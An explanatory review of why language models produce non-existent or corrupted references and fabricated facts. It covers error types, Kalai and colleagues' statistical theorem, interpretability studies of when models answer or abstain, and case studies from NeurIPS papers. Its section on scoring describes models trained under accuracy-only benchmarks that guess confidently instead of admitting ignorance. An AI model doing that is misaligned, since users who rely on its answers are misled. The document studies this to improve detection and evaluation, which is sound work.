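# Hallucinated citations and fabricated facts in long sessions with language models: rates, detection and user checking

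## Kinds of false citation and the terms used

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often include references when they draft essays, court filings and scientific papers. Some of these references are to works that do not exist. Others name a real work but give the wrong authors or year, or credit it with a claim it does not contain. Researchers tend to call all of these errors "hallucination", a word they also use for factual errors with no reference attached. This broad use is a problem because each kind of error needs a different check, and because two studies that both report hallucinations may have counted different things.

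### How a model writes a reference

Models work in tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software around it picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write the probability of a whole passage as a product of these single steps:

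p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each w is a token, and the bar means "given". The probabilities come from training, in which developers feed the model an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, notes that no statement in the training text is labelled true or false and that the text contains only examples of fluent writing.

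A bibliography is easy for a language model to imitate because millions of real references follow the same pattern of surname, initial, year, title in the vocabulary of the field, journal, volume and page numbers. The model learns this pattern as thoroughly as it learns spelling. But no pattern determines which title belongs to which authors, so the model has to learn each pairing as a separate fact. When it hasn't learned a pairing, it still produces a surname, a year and a plausible title, without consulting a catalogue. It may well reproduce a famous reference correctly, but it generates real and false references by the same steps, and the two look alike on the page. Kalai and colleagues remark that a neural network is less reliable here than a simple database of publication titles compiled from its own training data.

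### Turns, sessions and context

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. A session is a continuous piece of work over many turns. Earlier text in a session shapes later replies because it stays in the context, which is all the text a model can read when it writes a reply. According to *Context windows*, in the technical documentation of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, the context includes the user's messages, any documents and images, the results of searches and other tools, and the model's own earlier replies. A false reference from the second turn is therefore still in the context at the third. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of models over conversations of several turns, reproduced this by giving the model the whole dialogue with every new question.

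A context has a maximum size, up to a million tokens on many of Anthropic's current models, and a session can outgrow it. Some chat products then drop the oldest messages. Others use compaction, in which a model replaces the long history with a summary. Anthropic's help page *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans* describes compaction as automatic when a conversation nears its limit. After compaction, an article the user pasted in at the start may be reduced to a few sentences of paraphrase.

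When a model uses web search, it writes a query, and separate software runs the query and adds the results to the context as text. If the results include the right title, the model can copy it instead of composing one from learned patterns. Research agents, which search, read and write a cited report over many steps, repeat this cycle many times. But the model still writes token by token, and nothing in that process forces the finished reference to match the page that the search returned.

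### Four errors and how to catch them

A non-existent reference names a work that was never published. In one test, Fan and colleagues made up a paper called "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials" and asked models who wrote it. A model that named any authors would have produced a non-existent reference. The title is convincing because its terms all come from real physics. *CiteCheck* (2026), which trains detectors on artificial examples, creates such titles by blending the terminology of two neighbouring subfields and adding an invented method or dataset. Readers can guard against non-existent references with an existence check, which means searching for the title in a library catalogue or scholarly index.

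That search is not enough to catch a corrupted reference, which points to a real work but gets its authors, title, venue, date or identifier wrong. For example, "Measuring short-form factuality in large language models" is a 2024 paper by Wei and colleagues that introduced a set of test questions called SimpleQA. A reference with that exact title, dated 2022 and credited to a different team, would be corrupted. A title search would find the paper, and a hurried reader would stop there without comparing every detail with the published record, which is necessary to catch the error. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected faulty references from real manuscripts, then made more of the same kind. They added invented people to genuine author lists, dropped real authors, swapped given and family names, replaced a conference with a related one and changed years. They also altered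 DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to articles, which a reader has to follow to tell whether they are correct.

Hallucinated citations comprise non-existent and corrupted references. An unsupported claim is a different failure, because the reference itself can be flawless. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the same SimpleQA paper for the statement that SimpleQA gathers challenging questions on diverse topics and "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the citation was accurate, but Wei and colleagues had required answers that do not change over time. The error is easy to miss because most of the sentence is right. Only a support check, in which the reader opens the source and looks for the claim, will find it, and reading the abstract may not be enough. An invented quotation is an especially bad case. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations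 in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) lists quoted text that does not appear on the cited page as a failure that needs separate study.

Finally, a fabricated fact is a specific false statement with no source behind it, cited or not. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, all three gave wrong answers: "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", "Perfect Guard Group Buy" and the name of an investment fund. The reader has no reference to follow and has to work out where to look for independent evidence. The answer itself also gives little sign that it is false. OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all false, but someone who asked only once would have seen a single ordinary-looking date.

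One sentence can contain several of these errors, and finding one does not show whether the others are present. If a reference does not exist, the statement it was meant to support may still be true, but the reader has to look for other evidence.

### Where studies draw the line

Corrupted and non-existent references are harder to tell apart than their definitions imply. OpenAI also asked the chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and received three wrong titles. Kalai did write a dissertation, so each answer could count as a real work with a garbled title, but a title search would find nothing, which suggests a non-existent work. Shi and colleagues place false titles on a spectrum, from those with one technical term replaced, to paraphrases that keep the topic but match no publication, to titles the model invents.

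Researchers use different rules to decide such cases. Shi and colleagues compare five fields with the published record: title, authors, web address or identifier, venue and year. Each field scores 1 if it matches and 0 if it does not, and they multiply the scores, so a single mismatch makes the whole reference fake. They allow variant spellings of names and differences between a preprint and its journal version. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 111 million references, looks only for titles that do not exist. It therefore misses references with a real title and entirely false authors, which Shi and colleagues count as fake. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the title rule with that of a biomedical audit in *The Lancet*, which required both that the record behind the identifier conflict with the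 citation and that the cited title be missing from the major databases. The *Lancet* rule also misses many corrupted references.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, does not count a reference as hallucinated for omitting authors or a venue if the details it gives are correct and identify the work. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) adds an intermediate class, "potential", for references that automatic checks cannot safely settle. This class includes blog posts, code repositories and forum threads. It also includes references with a page number or publisher that no index records, because a gap in an index is not evidence that the detail was invented. The checker can call such a detail hallucinated only if a record contradicts it.

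Web addresses need a separate rule because real pages disappear. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* takes addresses that no longer open and checks each one in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. It classes a link as stale if the archive holds a copy from any date, and as hallucinated if it holds none. This rule wrongly labels a link as hallucinated if it led to a real page that the archive never captured.

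### Two meanings of "hallucination"

These differences reflect an older disagreement about what "hallucination" means. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), researchers in machine translation first used the word for output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any content that the original document did not support, even if it was true. When models began to answer questions without a source document, the word came to cover false statements about the world. Kalai and colleagues use it in this later sense, for "confident, plausible falsehoods". Fan and colleagues keep to the older sense of unsupported content, and say that a model hallucinates when neither its training nor the documents in its context support what it wrote.

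*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows how the choice of definition affects which answers count as hallucinations. In one example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in December 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers that they took place in Tokyo in 2021. This is false, since Paris hosted the Games in 2024. A count of falsehoods would include the answer, but Bang and colleagues exclude it because it agrees with the training data. In another, a model is given a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document. Bang and colleagues count the reply "Paris" as a hallucination, although Paris did host the Games, because it contradicts the document.

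Both meanings usually apply to a non-existent reference, which is false and has no source. They differ on inherited mistakes. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of papers at computational linguistics conferences, notes that faulty references can originate in secondary sources. If a model learns a wrong page number from the web and repeats it, the reference is corrupted, but the model has not hallucinated by Bang and colleagues' definition. Conversely, an unsupported claim may be true even though the cited paper doesn't contain it.

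A reader who wants to rely on a text will care more about truth. Bang and colleagues defend the narrower meaning, arguing that the two problems need different fixes. Abstention, in which a model says it does not know, prevents invention but adds no knowledge, while supplying up-to-date documents does add some. But outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contain, so Bang and colleagues build questions from Wikipedia and assume that most advanced models have trained on it. Fan and colleagues object that an answer may conflict with Wikipedia and still rest on some other source the model learned from. They instead make the model cite its sources and then check those sources.

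Liu and colleagues try to cover the different meanings of "hallucination" with one definition. An evaluator first specifies a "reference world", the body of facts to judge a text against, and a policy for deciding which source wins when sources conflict. A text contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by those standards. The definition doesn't settle which reference world to choose, but it lets each study state its choice instead of disputing what the word means.

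### Why citations can be measured

Checking ordinary prose for false statements is slow because somebody has to split the text into separate claims, find evidence for each and judge whether the evidence fits. Wording matters at every step, since "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, as Liu and colleagues point out. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check the claims in ten replies about research papers, somewhat more than 120 in total, and this took around ten hours.

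References are far easier to check because they come in a standard form and scholarly indexes list most of the works they could name. Zhao and colleagues chose references to study hallucination in general because a cited reference "exists or it does not". They add that science, with its indexes and editors, is probably the best case for catching invented material, so other fields may fare worse. That is a reasonable guess for references, but it applies less to unsupported claims, which an index cannot reveal in any field.

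A cited work either exists or does not, but a checker sees only whether a search found it. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported a rate of "phantom" citations, which the second version withdrew after a re-audit. The software that extracted references from PDF files had run identifiers into the text that followed, deleted the spaces in titles and mistaken pieces of tables for references. These errors produced entries that no database could match, just as invented works would. Badalova and Mayr also warn that databases do not cover some real works. Zhao and colleagues address both problems by measuring how many references went unmatched before language models were widely used, and attributing only the later excess to hallucination. Their method estimates hallucinated references across a whole literature, but an editor cannot use it to determine whether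 a particular unmatched reference is invented.

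## Why models invent references instead of admitting ignorance

OpenAI's researchers asked a chatbot for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three false dates. The model's lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain why it answered, because it could easily have produced "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues give two reasons in their *Nature* article of April 2026: early training makes some false statements statistically unavoidable, and the tests that developers later use to compare models reward guessing more than admitting ignorance.

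### From writing statements to judging them

Language models first learn to predict the next token, a stage called pretraining. Post-training then uses example dialogues, ratings and rewards to turn the pretrained model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues' central theorem concerns pretraining. They assume that the training text contains no errors, which rules out the explanation that models repeat mistakes they have read.

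Their proof links writing to a simpler task, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. In the sorting test, half the statements come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and to label it an error otherwise. The theorem then sets a minimum for how often the model writes something false:

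err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and errᵢᵢᵥ (for "is it valid") is the share of the sorting test that the rule gets wrong. |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and how often those statements occur in the source of the training text.

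The factor of two arises because each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test. The rule wrongly accepts an error when the model gives it a probability above the cutoff of 1/|E|. The model's probability of writing that error is therefore at least twice the error's share of the test. The rule can also wrongly reject valid statements that fall below the cutoff. A well-calibrated model gives the statements below the cutoff the same total probability as they have in the source text. But each valid statement there gets at most 1/|E|, so valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and errors account for the rest.

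As an example of the theorem, suppose the training text omits a person's birthday and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is true and 364 are errors, so the cutoff is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff, so the rule rejects them all, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the sorting test, so errᵢᵢᵥ is 1/2. No date lies above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual rate is 364/365. Both are about 99.7%.

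The minimum is only meaningful if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A model that always writes "I don't know" never states a falsehood. The theorem allows this because such a model is very badly calibrated, with all its probability on one sentence that makes up little of the training text. OpenAI can therefore endorse the theorem and still reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A model can abstain, but pretraining alone doesn't teach it to abstain whenever it should, even if the training text contains plenty of abstentions.

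### Facts that appear only once

Sorting is easy for spelling, where the same patterns recur across thousands of words. It is hard for birthdays because nothing else about a person predicts the date. For arbitrary facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific minimum. It depends on the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N:

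err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and ln is the natural logarithm. The result holds with at least 99% probability. If 20% of a billion birthday examples are singletons, the two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each, so a well-calibrated model would get at least 19% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is near zero. The formula therefore gives no useful minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

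A model's error rate depends on the facts it has seen only once because they provide an estimate of the facts it has not seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Similarly, a birdwatcher whose notebook is full of species recorded only once may well see a new species next, while one who has recorded every species dozens of times is unlikely to.

Miao and Kearns tested the relationship with controlled simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared once. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training set, worsened the model's calibration and in some cases halved its hallucinations, which fits the role of δ in the formula.

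### Rarely cited papers

Kalai and colleagues do not expect many publications to be singletons, meaning facts that appear only once in the training data. A paper that few people cite looks like one, because its details follow no rule and the full reference may appear in very few places. But researchers publicise their work, so a paper usually appears on a personal web page, in a CV and on a publication server as well as in the journal. References have still been a prominent source of hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that language models may represent them badly.

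Kalai and colleagues illustrate a bad representation with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model completes "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because it uses only the words "out of". If both sentences are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong, however much text it was trained on. Current models use far more context, and Kalai and colleagues do not identify which feature of these models' design would garble a reference, so this part of the explanation is still a conjecture.

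Models do seem to recall frequently cited papers more accurately. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty computer science topics, without web search, and checked the answers in Google Scholar. Of the 100 references, 15 were fully correct, 68 named a real paper but got details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Accuracy rose with citation count, and Niimi puts the start of reliable recall at around 90 citations and near-perfect recall at 1,248. These figures come from a small sample, and the higher one is the citation count of the least-cited paper in the near-perfect group. GPT-4.1 also gave the wrong year, venue and last author for a paper with 12,218 citations. The prompt may have contributed to the errors, since it required formatted references with no explanation, which discouraged the model from declining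 to answer, although it could leave uncertain fields blank.

Niimi's comparison of individual details may reconcile the two views of references. GPT-4.1 became more accurate on titles and first authors at fairly low citation counts, but the co-authors and journal names it gave were mostly wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. Niimi's explanation is that people mention a paper's title and first author in many places but rarely give the journal or page numbers outside a reference list. A paper can therefore appear often in a model's training data while some of its details are almost singletons.

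### Why guessing scores better

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain on such details, and hallucination rates have fallen considerably since the early models. Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring slows this progress. Under plain accuracy, a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. If a model is 40% sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.4 points on average, and even at 4% it scores better than abstaining. If each error instead loses 3 points, the guess at 40% is worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, so the model does better to abstain. In general, with a penalty of L points per error, guessing has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3.

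How two OpenAI models rank depends on whether the score penalizes errors. On the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first. Subtracting one point for each error would put GPT-5-mini first, with a score of −4.8 against −56.2 for o4-mini.

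Most leaderboards rank models by accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even under its instructions, "I don't know" could score lower than a helpful answer that contains factual errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) likewise finds no reward for abstaining in four dominant benchmarks. Developers use these scores to choose training data and methods, so a technique that prevents errors but loses a few correct answers can appear to make a model worse. Human ratings may add to the pressure to guess. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a reward that favours length and confidence over accuracy trains a model to produce detailed inventions.

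Taking errors into account can change which system ranks first. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, first scored each system only on how well it fulfilled the request and then took hallucinated claims into account. A system built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from first place to fourth, and one built on GPT-5.6 Sol rose from fifth to first, though some neighbouring ranks were too close to separate reliably. This supports the claim that scoring affects which systems win, but it doesn't measure how much past scoring led models to guess. Kalai and colleagues don't measure that either, but they show that an incentive to guess exists and that developers have reason to follow it.

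### Stating the penalty in the question

One proposed remedy is the open rubric, which tells the model before it answers how errors and abstentions will be scored. For example, evaluators might tell the model that a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, so it should abstain if it is less than 50% sure. If errors carried no penalty, they would tell it to make its best guess. One test can then measure both what a model knows and whether it adjusts its guessing to the penalty for errors.

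Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA questions to test whether open rubrics would favour a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Without a rubric, the safeguard cut errors but also lowered accuracy, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three models' scores also rose. When the rubric set no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which slightly improved every score.

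The models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but still too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The experiment shows only that open rubrics would make the safeguard look worthwhile. No one trained a model under the new scores to see whether it invented less.

Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. A model could learn to be careful when given a rubric and still guess in ordinary use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) instead withholds the scoring rule from the systems it tests, which answer from retrieved documents. It subtracts 4 points for each error, so guessing raises the expected score only above 80% confidence. Because the systems don't know this, the test measures their default behavior, which matters more to someone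 who simply asks for five references. However, the tester has to decide how bad an error is, and a system built for different stakes may lose points for a reasonable choice.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that no scoring rule can help because a model cannot detect when it lacks grounds for an answer. On this view, "I don't know" is just another phrase the model has learned to produce in certain contexts. The SimpleQA results count against the strongest version of this claim, because withholding answers that disagreed would not have improved a model's scores if it had no usable information about its own reliability. But the scores below zero show that models make poor use of whatever information they have, and experiments on their internal workings suggest some reasons.

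### How a model settles on answering

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a further block of calculations known as an MLP. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running list of numbers, and the final list determines a score for each possible next token. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, used these scores to study how a model decides to answer. They compared the best-scoring token that could begin an abstention, such as the start of "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", with the best-scoring token of any other kind:

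Δ(x) = z_c(x) − z_a(x)

For a question x, z_c is the score of the best token that begins an answer, and z_a is the score of the best token that begins an abstention. The commit-abstain margin, Δ, is z_c minus z_a. If Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the margin in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Some of the test questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. On average, the margin favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. If one answerable and one unanswerable question were compared, the margin would be lower for the unanswerable one about 81% of the time. The margin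 also favoured abstaining on about 32% of the questions the models could have answered.

To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable dial to every head and MLP. They tuned the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to open or close them all. Parts whose dials resisted the pressure mattered to the decision. They made up about 5% of a typical model, and the team named them the Commit-Abstain Circuit. The parts that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers. Over the first 60 to 70% of the layers, they outnumber the parts that promote abstaining by more than two to one, and the totals even out only near the end. When one Qwen model replied to an unanswerable question, the late shift towards abstaining lowered the margin only to +3.25, so the model answered.

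Timing is part of the problem, but the signals to abstain are also weak. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified those signals up to threefold, the share of unanswerable questions that models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but wrongful abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even a thousandfold boost left some unjustified answers, while a tenfold boost to the parts that promote answering nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions.

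Removing the parts of the circuit that promote answering made the models answer more often, which complicates this account. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these parts also help to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so the circuit can't be described simply as some parts that promote answering and others that weakly suppress it.

Earlier work had found another way that models make the same mistake. Kazei (2026) recounts in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* that Ferrando and colleagues found patterns of activity in Google's Gemma 2 that respond to familiar people and things and suppress refusals. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed this in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Recognising a name is useful evidence that a model can answer, but it can be misleading if the model has learned the name and not the fact in question. For example, a well-known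 scientist's name might suppress "I don't know" even though the model has not learned the title of the paper the user wants. This would fit Fan and colleagues' finding that niche items cause more errors than invented ones, since an invented name is less likely to seem familiar.

### Whether a model "knows" that a reference is false

These findings do not establish that a model knows its reference is false and gives it anyway. Models do have some internal information about whether a question is answerable. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate program to read the activity of the circuit and decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the margin, and it cut wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. This result shows only that the activity contains a useful signal. The model may not use that signal, and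 the signal may not concern truth.

Kazei examined the last possibility by testing how well a program could predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. A question that mentions a recent year, for example, is likely to be about something the model never learned. The main tests covered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. On Kazei's own set of 784 questions, predictions based on Qwen3-1.7B's internal state were at most about 3 percentage points better than predictions based on the question, a difference within the noise. On two standard sets of trivia questions, the advantage of using the internal state was 21 to 25 points for Llama 3.2 3B, 5.7 times Qwen's advantage on one set and 2.2 times on the other. Kazei notes that Llama's developers had trained it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, while the published accounts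 of the other two models describe no such step. This kind of self-knowledge may therefore depend on training.

Qwen's refusals had little to do with how uncertain it was. All 147 were responses to questions about events after its training data ended. It refused none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Asked who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, it confidently named the wrong man. A request for an obscure paper from before the cutoff is much like these questions, because nothing in it signals that the model should decline to answer.

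Kazei could also make Qwen begin a refusal by changing its internal state, but in about two-thirds of those replies the model went back to answering. Forcing only the opening words had the same effect. The intervention seems to have controlled how the reply began rather than any lasting recognition that the answer was missing.

The gap between Qwen and Llama is a reason not to generalise from small open models to the much larger ones behind commercial chatbots. Researchers study small models because they can inspect and alter every part of them, which outsiders cannot do with most commercial systems. Nguyen and colleagues repeated part of their work on models with 27 and 35 billion parameters and found a similar circuit, but they did not test the leading commercial models. They also did not examine wrong answers to questions that do have an answer. A request for papers on a topic usually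 has plenty of correct answers, and the model errs by supplying a false one. When it lists references, the model must also either answer or abstain at each entry, after it has already begun to answer.

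## How real details are combined into false references and claims

A false reference is often convincing because most of its parts are real. For example, a reference in a paper on compressing language models at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, credits "Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference: A whitepaper" to Itay Hubara, Matthieu Courbariaux, Daniel Soudry, Rami El-Yaniv and Yoshua Bengio. It gives the year as 2017 and includes an identifier from the preprint server arXiv. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list it among references they attribute to generative AI. Their employer, GPTZero, sells software that checks citations.

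The title is real, but *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* is a whitepaper with only one author, Krishnamoorthi (2018). The five people are also real, but one first name is wrong. The fourth author of both *Binarized Neural Networks* (Hubara, Courbariaux and colleagues, 2016) and *Quantized Neural Networks* (Hubara, Courbariaux and colleagues, 2018) is Ran El-Yaniv, not Rami. According to Shmatko and colleagues, the identifier leads to yet another paper. The identifier's first four digits stand for December 2016, a year and a half before the whitepaper came out. The year given, 2017, matches neither the whitepaper nor the two papers by Hubara's team.

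The reference is therefore corrupted, but almost nothing in it is invented. A specialist would recognise the names as those of experts on the subject, and the link would open a real paper. Even "Rami" may come from the initial in "R. El-Yaniv", which is how many bibliographies would print the name. Shmatko and colleagues list expanding an initial into a full first name among the typical errors of language models. This explanation of "Rami" is a guess, since nobody observed a model writing the reference.

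Another reference on the list combines details from two papers. It credits Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba with "DeepFM", a method for predicting clicks on advertisements, and places it at a 2015 conference. The title is from a real paper, but the names, conference and year are from a different one, in which Kingma and Ba introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks.

### Ansari's five categories

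Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, gave each of the 100 references on GPTZero's list a main label for the fault that a person checking it would notice most and a second label for another fault.

| Category | What is wrong | Main label | Second label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | Nothing matches a real work | 66 | 1 |
| Partial attribute corruption | Real and false details are mixed | 27 | 3 |
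| Identifier hijacking | A working identifier leads to a different paper | 4 | 29 |
| Placeholder hallucination | Template text remains, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 | 4 |
| Semantic hallucination | A plausible title matches no work | 1 | 63 |

Ansari concludes that every reference combined several kinds of failure. GPTZero's comments do show that authors, title and venue are often wrong together, but the 100% figure is partly a result of giving every reference two labels. The categories also overlap. Most total fabrications contain an invented title that uses the right vocabulary, which counts as semantic hallucination, and 50 of the 66 have that as their second label.

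"Total fabrication" is also too strong a term for many of the 66 citations. Ansari defines it as having no overlap with any real work, but one example, a paper on avatars attributed to "John Smith and Jane Doe", lists a real engineering journal. Others list real conferences, and some include identifiers that lead to real papers.

One of these references credits Mehdi Azabou and others with a 2022 paper called "Mineclip: Multimodal neural exploration of clip latents for automatic video annotation". Ansari describes it as a total fabrication with a hijacked identifier. The researchers who cited it in their NeurIPS paper later told GPTZero that they had meant "Mine your own view", a 2021 paper whose first author is Azabou. The false version kept the first author and the opening word, and changed nearly everything else. This weakens Ansari's conclusion that language models tend to invent references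 instead of corrupting real ones, because a reference that matches nothing may be a real one with too many errors to recognise.

Ansari also suggests that models may copy false references from their training data, giving one example. The NeurIPS paper and the first version of an earlier preprint both cite a non-existent paper called "Neuralrgb-d". However, both texts present a method called NFL-BA (near-field light bundle adjustment), so the preprint looks like a draft of the NeurIPS paper. Its authors could simply have kept the reference.

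The split between fabrication and corruption also depends on how GPTZero chose the references. Its software flags citations that it cannot find online, and its staff then exclude errors that a person could plausibly have made. Both steps favour references that are badly wrong. When Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers directly and checked every answer, corrupted references outnumbered non-existent ones by four to one. Ansari's 66% therefore applies to conspicuous errors that authors and reviewers missed, and is a poor guide to what models usually produce.

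### How a familiar answer displaces the right one

Nobody has traced how Hubara's team came to be credited with Krishnamoorthi's title, but experiments on other errors show how a common association can override a rarer, correct one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this "knowledge overshadowing" in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. In one example, they asked a model for a famous singer in North Korea, and it answered "Kim Jong Un" because "North Korea" had outweighed "singer". They also asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". It named Kaplan, who wrote a different, much better-known paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size.

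Zhang and colleagues studied this effect by training models on artificial pairs of statements. The statements in each pair share most of their tokens, and the few that differ determine the right continuation. For example, "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". If the first phrase is far more common in training, the model may complete both with "Year". Every training statement was correct, so the models could not have learned these errors from false text.

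The measure of overshadowing, R, is a ratio. Its numerator is how often the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt, where it is wrong. Its denominator is how often the model gives that answer to the common prompt, where it is right. R rose with the logarithm of P, the number of common statements for each rare one:

R(P) = α log(P/P꜀)

Here α and P꜀ are constants fitted to the results. Because of the logarithm, going from 2 common statements per rare one to 4 raises R as much as going from 50 to 100. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since an error rate cannot grow forever. R followed the same pattern as the shared wording became longer relative to the distinguishing words. If this carries over to references, errors are especially likely for a paper whose title differs from a famous one by only a word or two.

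Zhang and colleagues then used the fitted formulas to predict how often existing models would make errors after further training on made-up facts. Their predictions missed the actual rate by 8.0% on average, equivalent to predicting 46% when the true rate is 50%. This is good evidence for the pattern in controlled data. For commercial models, the evidence is a few chosen examples, because outsiders cannot count how often each fact appears in those models' training text.

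R also rose with model size, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to larger models more heavily compressing what they learn. This doesn't show that larger models invent more references, because R covers only one kind of error and a larger model may also remember many more papers correctly.

A model can still have the rarer fact when overshadowing keeps it out of the answer. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the full question with its predictions when the overshadowed words were hidden, then favoured answers that depended on those words. On one synthetic test, this raised the share of correct answers from Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 21.6% to 49.5%, so the model had enough information to answer many more questions than it normally did.

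The pattern also appears in answers to ordinary factual questions. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that models' wrong answers tended to be more popular than the correct ones, or to occur more often alongside the subject of the question.

### Finding the words that trigger an error

Overshadowing explains why a common answer has an advantage, but it leaves open which words in a prompt produce a particular error. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, look for these words among subsequences, which are tokens that appear in a given order but not necessarily side by side. They measure the association between a subsequence s in the prompt and a piece of wording o in the reply:

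Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o | s) / P(o)]

P(o) is how often the wording appears in replies overall, and P(o | s) is how often it appears when the prompt contains s. A positive Ψ means s makes the wording more likely. On this account, a model gives a false answer when its associations with that answer are stronger than those with the true one. If both are weak, the choice is close to random, which fits facts the model has seen only once.

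Sun and colleagues looked for triggers by repeatedly replacing parts of a prompt and noting which remaining tokens kept producing the same error. They then put those tokens into new prompts and filled the gaps with random tokens or text from other models. Averaged over seven kinds of task, triggers half as long as the original prompt reproduced the error 46.5% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% of the time in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. The averages for triggers found by the best competing methods were 19.8% and 27.5%. For scientific references alone, the new method's triggers reproduced the error 30.1% of the time in Llama and 48.4% of the time in Olmo.

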